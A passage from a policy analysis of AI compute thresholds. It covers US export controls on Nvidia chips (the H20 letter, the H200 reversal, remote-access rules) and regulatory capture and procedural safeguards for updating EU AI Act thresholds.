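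Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Several export regulations let BIS impose a license requirement by informing a company that a particular item poses an unacceptable risk of a restricted use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes such a clause in the agency's latest rule. A letter can take effect immediately and binds the company that receives it. It does not change the general threshold, so the H20 was still below the published limits after Nvidia received its letter.

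BIS has much more discretion than the European Commission, which has to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII and defend its reasons in court. BIS can act without a hearing, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from most of the judicial review that overturned MetLife's designation. BIS does not normally publish its letters, and the public learned of this one from Nvidia's disclosure to investors.

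BIS has also used letters to support a general rule. In August 2022 it restricted the A100 and H100 by letter, six weeks before it published the first thresholds. In October 2023 it told Nvidia that the revision applied to its main data-center chips immediately, almost four weeks before it officially took effect, which left buyers less time to stockpile. The European Commission could similarly designate one efficient model first, then lower the threshold to cover others like it.

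The H20 letter led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). Like the fine in the earlier example, the charge penalizes a company for relying on a product just below the threshold. Designation under the AI Act would cost a developer less, because the developer could keep selling the model while meeting the extra duties.

### From the H20 to the H200

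The government reversed itself after three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license the H20, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. Sales did not recover, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's quarterly sales to customers billed in China had fallen to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

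In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS would review each application individually instead of presuming refusal.

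| Chip | TPP | Connection (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | about 8,000 |

The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, which the same administration had restricted eight months before Trump's announcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That makes sense if the threshold is meant to track the frontier, because Nvidia had moved on to the B200 and its successors. It makes much less sense if the threshold is meant to restrict a fixed level of capability, because a Chinese laboratory could do as much with an H200 in 2026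 as in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the decision was also meant to slow China's development of its own chips by keeping Chinese companies supplied with American ones. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

The January rule makes it harder to build another H20. According to its summary, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule to qualify. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that product to American customers, so a chip made only for China could not be shipped at all. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*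 (2026) points out that BIS still presumes refusal for re-exports to China, so routes through other countries stay closed.

By May 2026 the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The US administration never approved sales of the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, according to The Straits Times'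 *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips under the 2023 revision could apparently still rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. That many chips, running for a year at a third of their rated speed, could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the European threshold for models.

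Data centers that share computing work count as one, so a company cannot easily divide a large training run among several sites. It might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centers to run finished models.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief. A company that had relied on the earlier advice would have a strong complaint.

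### Delays and sales

Each delay in the table runs from the first public confirmation or detailed report of a chip to the restriction. For rentals, the delay starts with the 2023 revision.

| Response | Start | Restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |
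| Renting abroad | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 months |

Nvidia has not published separate sales figures for the A800 and H800. In November 2023 it told investors that China and other affected countries had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-center revenue in recent quarters. Its total data-center revenue was about $33 billion in the year to October 2023, which implies sales of $6.5 billion to $8.2 billion to those countries. These figures are an upper limit on sales of the two chips in China, because they include other products and countries.

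The H20 probably earned more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, forecast sales of more than $12 billion for 2024. Nvidia reported another $4.6 billion for the quarter in which the letter arrived, all from the ten weeks before it. At that rate, each week of delay was worth about $450 million in sales, although some customers may have bought early because they expected a ban. Nvidia could not ship a further $2.5 billion of orders that quarter, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia reports Q1 adjusted EPS ex-H20 charge impact 96c, consensus 93c* (2025).

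BIS spent these delays finding out what the chips could do and deciding whether to restrict them. Rulemaking procedure does not explain the delays, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from having to propose a rule and take comments before it acts, and a letter needs even less preparation. A faster procedure for European delegated acts would therefore remove only part of the delay in updating the AI Act's threshold.

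Nvidia adapted to each rule much faster than BIS responded to the new chips. The company said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before BIS published the first thresholds. Nvidia already knew roughly where they would be from the August letter. Before the 2023 revision, BIS discussed the new measures extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include industry members, so chipmakers may have had some idea of what was coming. Nvidia also saved time because it could modify existing designs.

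If the H20 would otherwise have sold for two years, 17 months was about 70% of its commercial life, compared with the 30% allowed in the earlier example. A restriction also doesn't remove chips already in China. DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, 14 months after BIS restricted those chips.

### Whether selling the chips was gaming

Nvidia could argue that it complied with thresholds the government had chosen. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both the processing-speed and connection-speed thresholds, so anyone reading it could see that a fast processor with a slow connection was exempt. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", which implies that it expected some sales to continue. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except for the most powerful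 ones.

But earlier that month she had warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that enabled AI work, she would control its export the next day. The H20 letter came 16 months later, under another president. Companies that heard both statements and watched the H20 sell freely throughout 2024 had good reason to think the government accepted the chip.

The reply is weaker for the A800 and H800. Nvidia changed the feature that triggered the rule and kept nearly all of the training capability the rule was meant to restrict. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had learned how capable such chips were, which suggests that the first threshold allowed them by mistake. With the H20, Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's processing performance. The threshold achieved much of its purpose for training but little for running models, and BIS had not written the 2023 rule to measure performance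 at running them.

### Chips are easier to measure than models

BIS can calculate a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's published specifications, and a laboratory can test a sample because every unit is the same. No comparable test can measure how much computation went into a model, so the European Commission has to rely mostly on the developer's figures. The Commission would face the disputes BIS had over which measure to use, and would also have to establish how much computation the developer used.

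A chip also has to cross a border, where the government can stop it, and only a few companies design chips that can train leading models. A developer can release a model's weights worldwide in an afternoon. But the AI Act's duties can still apply to a model's provider after release, whereas BIS has little control over an H800 once a Chinese company has installed it.

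## Capture, legitimacy and the safeguards proposed

The US government used its discretion to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip without a hearing, promise three months later to license it, and then arrange to take a share of the revenue. Critics of designation powers and updatable thresholds worry that AI regulators would use their discretion as freely, either to please the companies they supervise or to pressure foreign ones.

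### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. In his model, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, because they keep new competitors out. Later scholars widened the idea to include companies that weaken rules or discourage enforcement. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, neither industry influence nor a bad policy is enough on its own to count as capture.

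The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP might look like capture to someone who wants the law to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but someone who wants it to cover only the leading models would see an overdue update.

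According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Regulators who know they lack expertise turn to the leading developers for it, and those developers have a stake in the advice they give. This can happen without corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out in its case against a central AI regulator.

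Updating thresholds depends more on information from industry than designating models does. The AI Office can test a model, or hire someone to test it, before designating it. To lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient, the office has to know how fast training methods are improving across the industry, and developers keep much of that secret. But designation gives one company a great deal to lose, and so more reason to lobby hard.

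### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named information management, such as withholding details of how a model works. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with more information than they can assess.

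Most interviewees feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. One described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the AI Act while legislators were still negotiating it. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. That argument is weaker now that, by DeepSeek's own figures, R1 has rivaled o1 in mathematics at a small fraction of that cost. An established developer might well welcome the designation of such a rival.

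Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it was. The interviews took place before any regulator was enforcing a law on general-purpose models, so they provide more evidence about influence over legislators than over an agency that sets a threshold.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and the evasion or contested interpretation of existing laws. They also blame governments, describing, for example, how successive drafts weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models until protections for human rights became optional. But the count reflects what journalists cover, and Birhane and colleagues state that they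 did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Some of their instances, such as alleged breaches of copyright law, would not meet the narrower definition unless they also changed policy.

Accusations of capture can themselves serve industry. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* uses its title as a name for the tactic of alleging capture to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that make the accusation are sincere. Anyone who objects to discretion because of capture therefore has to show that the alternative, usually a fixed number or no rule, is less vulnerable to it.

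### Microsoft's requests

Microsoft's German subsidiary made the industry submission that urged the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025), from the German parliament's lobby register, shows that the company sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025. It was one of six papers on the AI Act that Microsoft sent the ministry in just over six months.

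By July, Germany was among the governments pushing for a higher threshold. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* also reports that Germany proposed revising the criteria for the systemic-risk category. No public evidence shows that Microsoft caused either step, and Germany had its own companies to protect.

Microsoft lobbied over how compute is counted as well as over the threshold itself. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it asked the Commission not to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. It also objected to adding a base model's compute to that of later modifications, partly because a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a minor change. The Commission did not fully grant the first request, but its one-third test for modifications by another company is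 closer to Microsoft's position on the second. These counting rules attract less attention than the threshold but can determine whether a model near it is covered.

Another request concerned the rule that lets a modified model skip some safety work if it is no more capable than an original that has already been through it. The draft code required the modified model to score no higher than the original on all leading general benchmarks. Microsoft proposed requiring this only in a majority of relevant benchmark categories, and suggested six categories. A modified model could then qualify even if it beat the original in two of the six, such as autonomy and software engineering, which are among the areas where an improvement might matter most for safety.

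### Rivals, foreign firms and political pressure

A regulator could also designate a model to help a domestic competitor. Of the six gatekeepers that the Commission named under the Digital Markets Act in 2023, five were American and one was Chinese, but all six had met numerical thresholds, so the pattern shows little about how regulators use discretion. Legislators can also favor local firms by choosing a threshold with those firms in mind. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company.

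Groups other than AI companies also have an interest in regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a central regulator would face pressure from lawyers, media companies, teachers, health care providers and others whose livelihoods AI threatens. Such groups could exploit the European criteria, because the Commission can designate a model for its reach alone. For example, a publishers' association whose real complaint was lost readers could argue for designating a chatbot because it is popular. The best protection is to require the Commission to explain how the model's reach creates a systemic risk.

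Pressure can also keep a regulator from acting. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. Officials who expected retaliation might decide that an American model fell just short of the frontier. The US financial council also stopped making designations, and its procedures changed with each administration, although the statutory test stayed the same.

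A court can annul a bad designation, but if the Commission never opens an inquiry, there is little to challenge. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the Commission to answer every qualified alert within a fixed period and to publish its reasons if it takes no action. The Commission would still be free to decide against designation.

### Developers who cannot know their status

A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can tell that it is below the threshold for the European presumption, but not whether the Commission will later find the model equivalent to the leading models, because that depends partly on what competitors release in the meantime. Investors may charge more for funding because of this uncertainty, and a small company may drop the project.

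In the earlier example, the stricter duties cost 10 over a model's life. Suppose a model would earn a profit of 4 without them. If the regulator designates models on release, the developer expects a loss once the probability of designation exceeds 40%. Deterring the release may be good if the model is dangerous, but society loses a useful product if it is harmless.

In the same example, deterring gaming took a probability of designation of at least 70%. A regulator can deter gaming without also deterring harmless projects if it predictably treats frontier-level models differently from ordinary ones. A developer planning a frontier-level model should expect designation, while one planning an ordinary model should be confident of avoiding it. Uncertainty does the most damage when officials designate few models but nobody can predict which ones.

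Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, are less worried about uncertainty. They recommend starting with broad safety principles under close supervision and moving toward specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and accept that more rules might be better if the assumption is wrong. The assumption seems reasonable for companies that spend billions but much less so for an efficient newcomer, the kind of developer most likely to be designated below the threshold. The paper is also mainly about the content of safety duties, and a company can work with a flexible duty more easily if it knows that the duty applies.

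Advance rulings would help. Tax authorities in many countries tell companies how they will treat a planned transaction. The AI Office could similarly give a provisional view on a planned model, on condition that the finished model matches the description and its test results. The office would need staff for this, and a developer could make repeated requests to find out exactly where the office draws the line.

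### How companies can capture a fixed number

Companies can influence a fixed number while legislators are writing it. In California, opponents of SB 53 won a higher revenue limit and the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions. A few months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that California bills would probably lose their updating mechanisms unless someone championed them. They cited SB 1047 as a bill with no updating except for inflation, which was true of its cost floors but not of its compute figures.

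Companies can also gain by preventing amendments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in three years' time will match one that would take 2.7 × 10^26 today. Blocking any change to the threshold for three years would therefore end up exempting models as capable as those that a 27-fold increase would exempt now. Blocking a change is also easier than passing one, because opponents of a bill only have to stop it at one stage.

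A fixed threshold becomes stricter in the sense that it covers more models as training runs grow. Large developers may therefore support updates that they expect to raise the threshold and oppose those that they expect to lower it. A numerical threshold protects individual companies from arbitrary treatment, but it offers much less protection against an industry that influences the legislature.

### Legal authority and democratic legitimacy

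A regulator has legal authority if a statute gives it a power and the courts would uphold its use. Article 290 and the American delegation doctrines limit that authority. Democratic legitimacy depends instead on whether the people affected have good reason to accept the regulator's decisions as made on their behalf. The American export bureau has legal authority to restrict a chip by letter, but the public cannot read the letter and judges can seldom review it. The EU's scientific panel may earn wide trust, but its advice is not legally binding.

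The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on citizens' participation and legitimacy based on good results. A fixed threshold adopted by a legislature has the first kind but loses the second as it goes out of date. An expert regulator can keep the threshold effective, but voters have little say in the regulator's decisions. Supporters of updating cannot answer this objection just by showing that experts would choose a better number, because "better" depends on what the threshold is for.

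Calculations of how a threshold would be updated suggest dividing the work between experts and elected legislators. Different estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient produced an eightfold range for a fixed-capability threshold after two years, a disagreement experts can reasonably settle. Choosing between a fixed-capability threshold and one that tracks the frontier made a 225-fold difference. Legislators should make that choice, because it is mostly about whether society wants to regulate the most advanced models of the day or every model above a certain level of danger.

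Legislators should also decide how demanding the duties are and who has to prove that a model belongs in the category. Experts can then estimate compute trends, choose tests and judge whether a model meets the statutory description. The AI Act roughly follows this division, except that it leaves the purpose of the threshold unclear.

### Purpose clauses and listed criteria

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in a personal capacity, say the main barriers to updating are sudden changes, agency overreach and a lack of expertise or staff. They recommend purpose clauses, specified evidence and criteria, periodic reviews, a competent updater, enough capacity for regular and urgent updates, and adequate notice with a chance to comment.

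A purpose clause states which models an update may bring under the law. It is meant to stop an agency from, for example, using a law on extreme risks to regulate everyday chatbots. The clause adds no delay once the law is in force, but it can be worded too broadly. One of Arnold and Bernardo's examples would allow updates to cover "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain", or models that substantially increase a named harm. The first criterion would include the world's best model for translating poetry. Legislators could avoid this by always requiring a link to serious harm.

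Under their other example, the regulator should try to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. This also limits overreach, but it keeps models in the category while the regulator is unsure, so it favors safety over certainty for developers.

Listed criteria, such as those in Annex XIII, make it harder to single out a disfavored company, because others can compare its model with similar ones. They also let developers estimate their chances of designation. But a developer can design around a closed list, just as it can keep training compute slightly below a threshold. Adding a criterion for "equivalent evidence of capability" would let the regulator consider new techniques, but it would make designation somewhat less predictable.

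### Reviews and the people who conduct them

Scheduled reviews tell companies when to expect a change and make it harder for a regulator to neglect an outdated threshold. Developers can time launches and disclosures around the dates, so the regulator also needs the power to hold urgent reviews. Arnold and Bernardo recommend capacity for both kinds of review.

A competent, well-funded updating body is the only safeguard on their list that also speeds up decisions. Staff who can run their own tests depend less on what developers choose to reveal. Wei and colleagues also recommend public investment in computing and independent funding for universities and auditors, so that officials can turn to sources other than developers. The Federal Reserve's slow response to the problems it found at Silicon Valley Bank showed that expertise alone is not enough.

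Conflict-of-interest rules address this pressure on individual officials. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete for whoever wrote the first AI rules, because those officials would have the best connections. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that some public officials own shares in companies under regulation, and that the researchers want binding rules on contact between government and industry. Bans on such shareholdings and waiting periods before officials join a developer would not directly delay a decision, but they can slow recruitment, since people who know how frontier models work have usually worked for the companies that build them. A regulator would lose less expertise by banning shareholdings than by banning former employees.

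### Public comments and published reasons

A regulator can publish a proposed threshold change and invite comments before adopting it. This gives companies warning and lets others dispute the industry's evidence. Critics fear that companies will overwhelm the process with technical material.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear using 2,664 substantial comments about AI submitted to ten US federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Companies were not clearly more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

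Citations are an imperfect measure, however. The evidence most needed by whoever updates a threshold, such as a developer's private data on training efficiency, would not appear as a citation. Companies can also exert influence through other channels, such as lobbying and private meetings. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023.

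It is also unclear how much public comments change rules. Tran and colleagues describe research finding that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often acknowledge a comment to protect the rule in court. Comments can therefore expose weak evidence without giving the public much power over the result.

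A 60-day comment period is tolerable for a threshold update. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, they grow about 28% in that time, which matters little for a threshold that regulators may move tenfold. But 60 days is more than half of the 110 that the regulator had for a designation in the earlier example. For designations, it makes more sense to give the provider a short period to respond and let the public comment on the general criteria beforehand.

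Published reasons help other companies check whether the regulator treats similar models alike. Writing them takes little extra time, since the regulator needs reasons to defend its decision in court anyway. But if it publishes the exact test score that led to a designation, the next developer can aim just below that score. The regulator can avoid this by describing the type of evidence instead and keeping some test questions secret, although the designated company's lawyers need enough detail to contest the result.

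### Rebuttal and appeal

Rebuttal and appeal protect developers from hostile or mistaken decisions. Their effect on gaming depends mainly on whether the duties apply while the case is pending.

A regulator could designate a model provisionally on the day of its release, with an independent panel required to confirm or cancel the decision within 60 days. In the earlier example, a developer that won its case would have spent about 1.6 on unnecessary duties, out of 10 for a full year. If the regulator instead had to complete an investigation as long as the one into iPadOS before imposing any duties, a developer gaming the threshold would save 6.5. A quick provisional decision therefore costs an innocent developer much less than a slow procedure saves a guilty one. Compensating developers that win their cases could reduce the unfairness further.

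Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exemptions for models that have fallen out of use or have not contributed to a particular risk after months on the market. These would spare harmless models without raising the threshold for everyone. Exemptions vary in who decides, what evidence the developer needs and how long they last. Letting developers certify themselves would be quickest, but it would also give anyone gaming the threshold another way to avoid the rules. It is safer for the regulator to grant temporary exemptions based on evidence.

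### Legislative vetoes, expiry dates and limits on change

A veto gives elected legislators a last check on an agency that exceeds its purpose, but it takes time. The largest training runs grow by nearly half during the EU's ordinary objection period for a delegated act. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision on its own. Both houses can pass a resolution overturning a rule, but the president can veto the resolution. Any legislative veto also gives lobbyists another chance to block a change, so it protects against overreach better than against capture. Applying a veto to individual designations would take up most of the 110 days and turn a judgment about evidence into a political vote.

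An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a power or a threshold, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. If the threshold simply lapses, developers gain by delaying its renewal. If the old threshold stays in force, they lose nothing by delaying. If a lower threshold automatically replaces it, they have a reason to provide evidence for the review, but a deadlock could bring harmless models under the law. Legislators could reduce that risk by choosing a modest automatic cut, such as to half the old number instead of a tenth of it.

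Legislators can also limit how far an agency may move a threshold. With a range of 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, they would know the largest change that the agency, or the companies lobbying it, could make. But a threshold that starts at 10^25 and rises with the frontier would reach the top of that range in about three years, and one lowered to match threefold annual efficiency gains would reach the bottom in about two. A limit on each year's change has a similar drawback. If the agency could raise the threshold no more than threefold a year, a threshold meant to track the frontier would be 3.6 times too low after three years.

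Rules that limit whether an agency may raise or lower the threshold are harder to justify. An agency that may only raise it cannot respond to distillation, and one that may only lower it cannot exempt older, weaker models as the frontier advances. A compromise would let the agency lower the threshold by up to half on its own but require legislative approval for larger cuts and for any increase. This would address a fear among people interviewed by Wei and colleagues that companies will mostly seek weaker rules. It would suit a law aimed at a fixed level of danger better than one aimed at the frontier, which would need approval for an increase almost every year.

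### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Gaming | Capture | Overreach | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | No delay | Weak check | Strong check if tied to serious harm | Some help |
| Listed criteria | Developers can design around a closed list | Makes favoritism easier to spot | Strong check | Strong help |
| Scheduled reviews | Developers can time launches; urgent reviews reduce this | Makes inaction visible | Little effect | Strong help |
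| Competent, funded updater | Faster detection and response | Less reliance on developers; political pressure remains | Little effect | Faster guidance |
| Notice and comment | Small cost for updates, large for designations | Lets outsiders challenge industry evidence | Early warning | Strong help for updates |
| Published reasons | Little delay, but may reveal what to avoid | Exposes unequal treatment | Helps courts review decisions | Past decisions become a guide |
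| Conflict-of-interest rules | May slow recruitment | Direct check on personal interests | Little effect | Little effect |
| Rebuttal and appeal | Low cost if duties apply meanwhile | Checks hostile decisions better than lenient ones | Strong check | Corrects errors after the fact |
| Legislative veto | Months of delay | Another chance for lobbyists to block a change | Strong check | Longer wait for a final number |
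| Expiry date | Rewards delay unless a stricter number takes over | Forces a review, which companies may also lobby | Ends powers nobody renews | Uncertainty near the deadline |
| Limits on change | Number may fall behind technology | Caps what lobbying can win | Strong check | Strong help |
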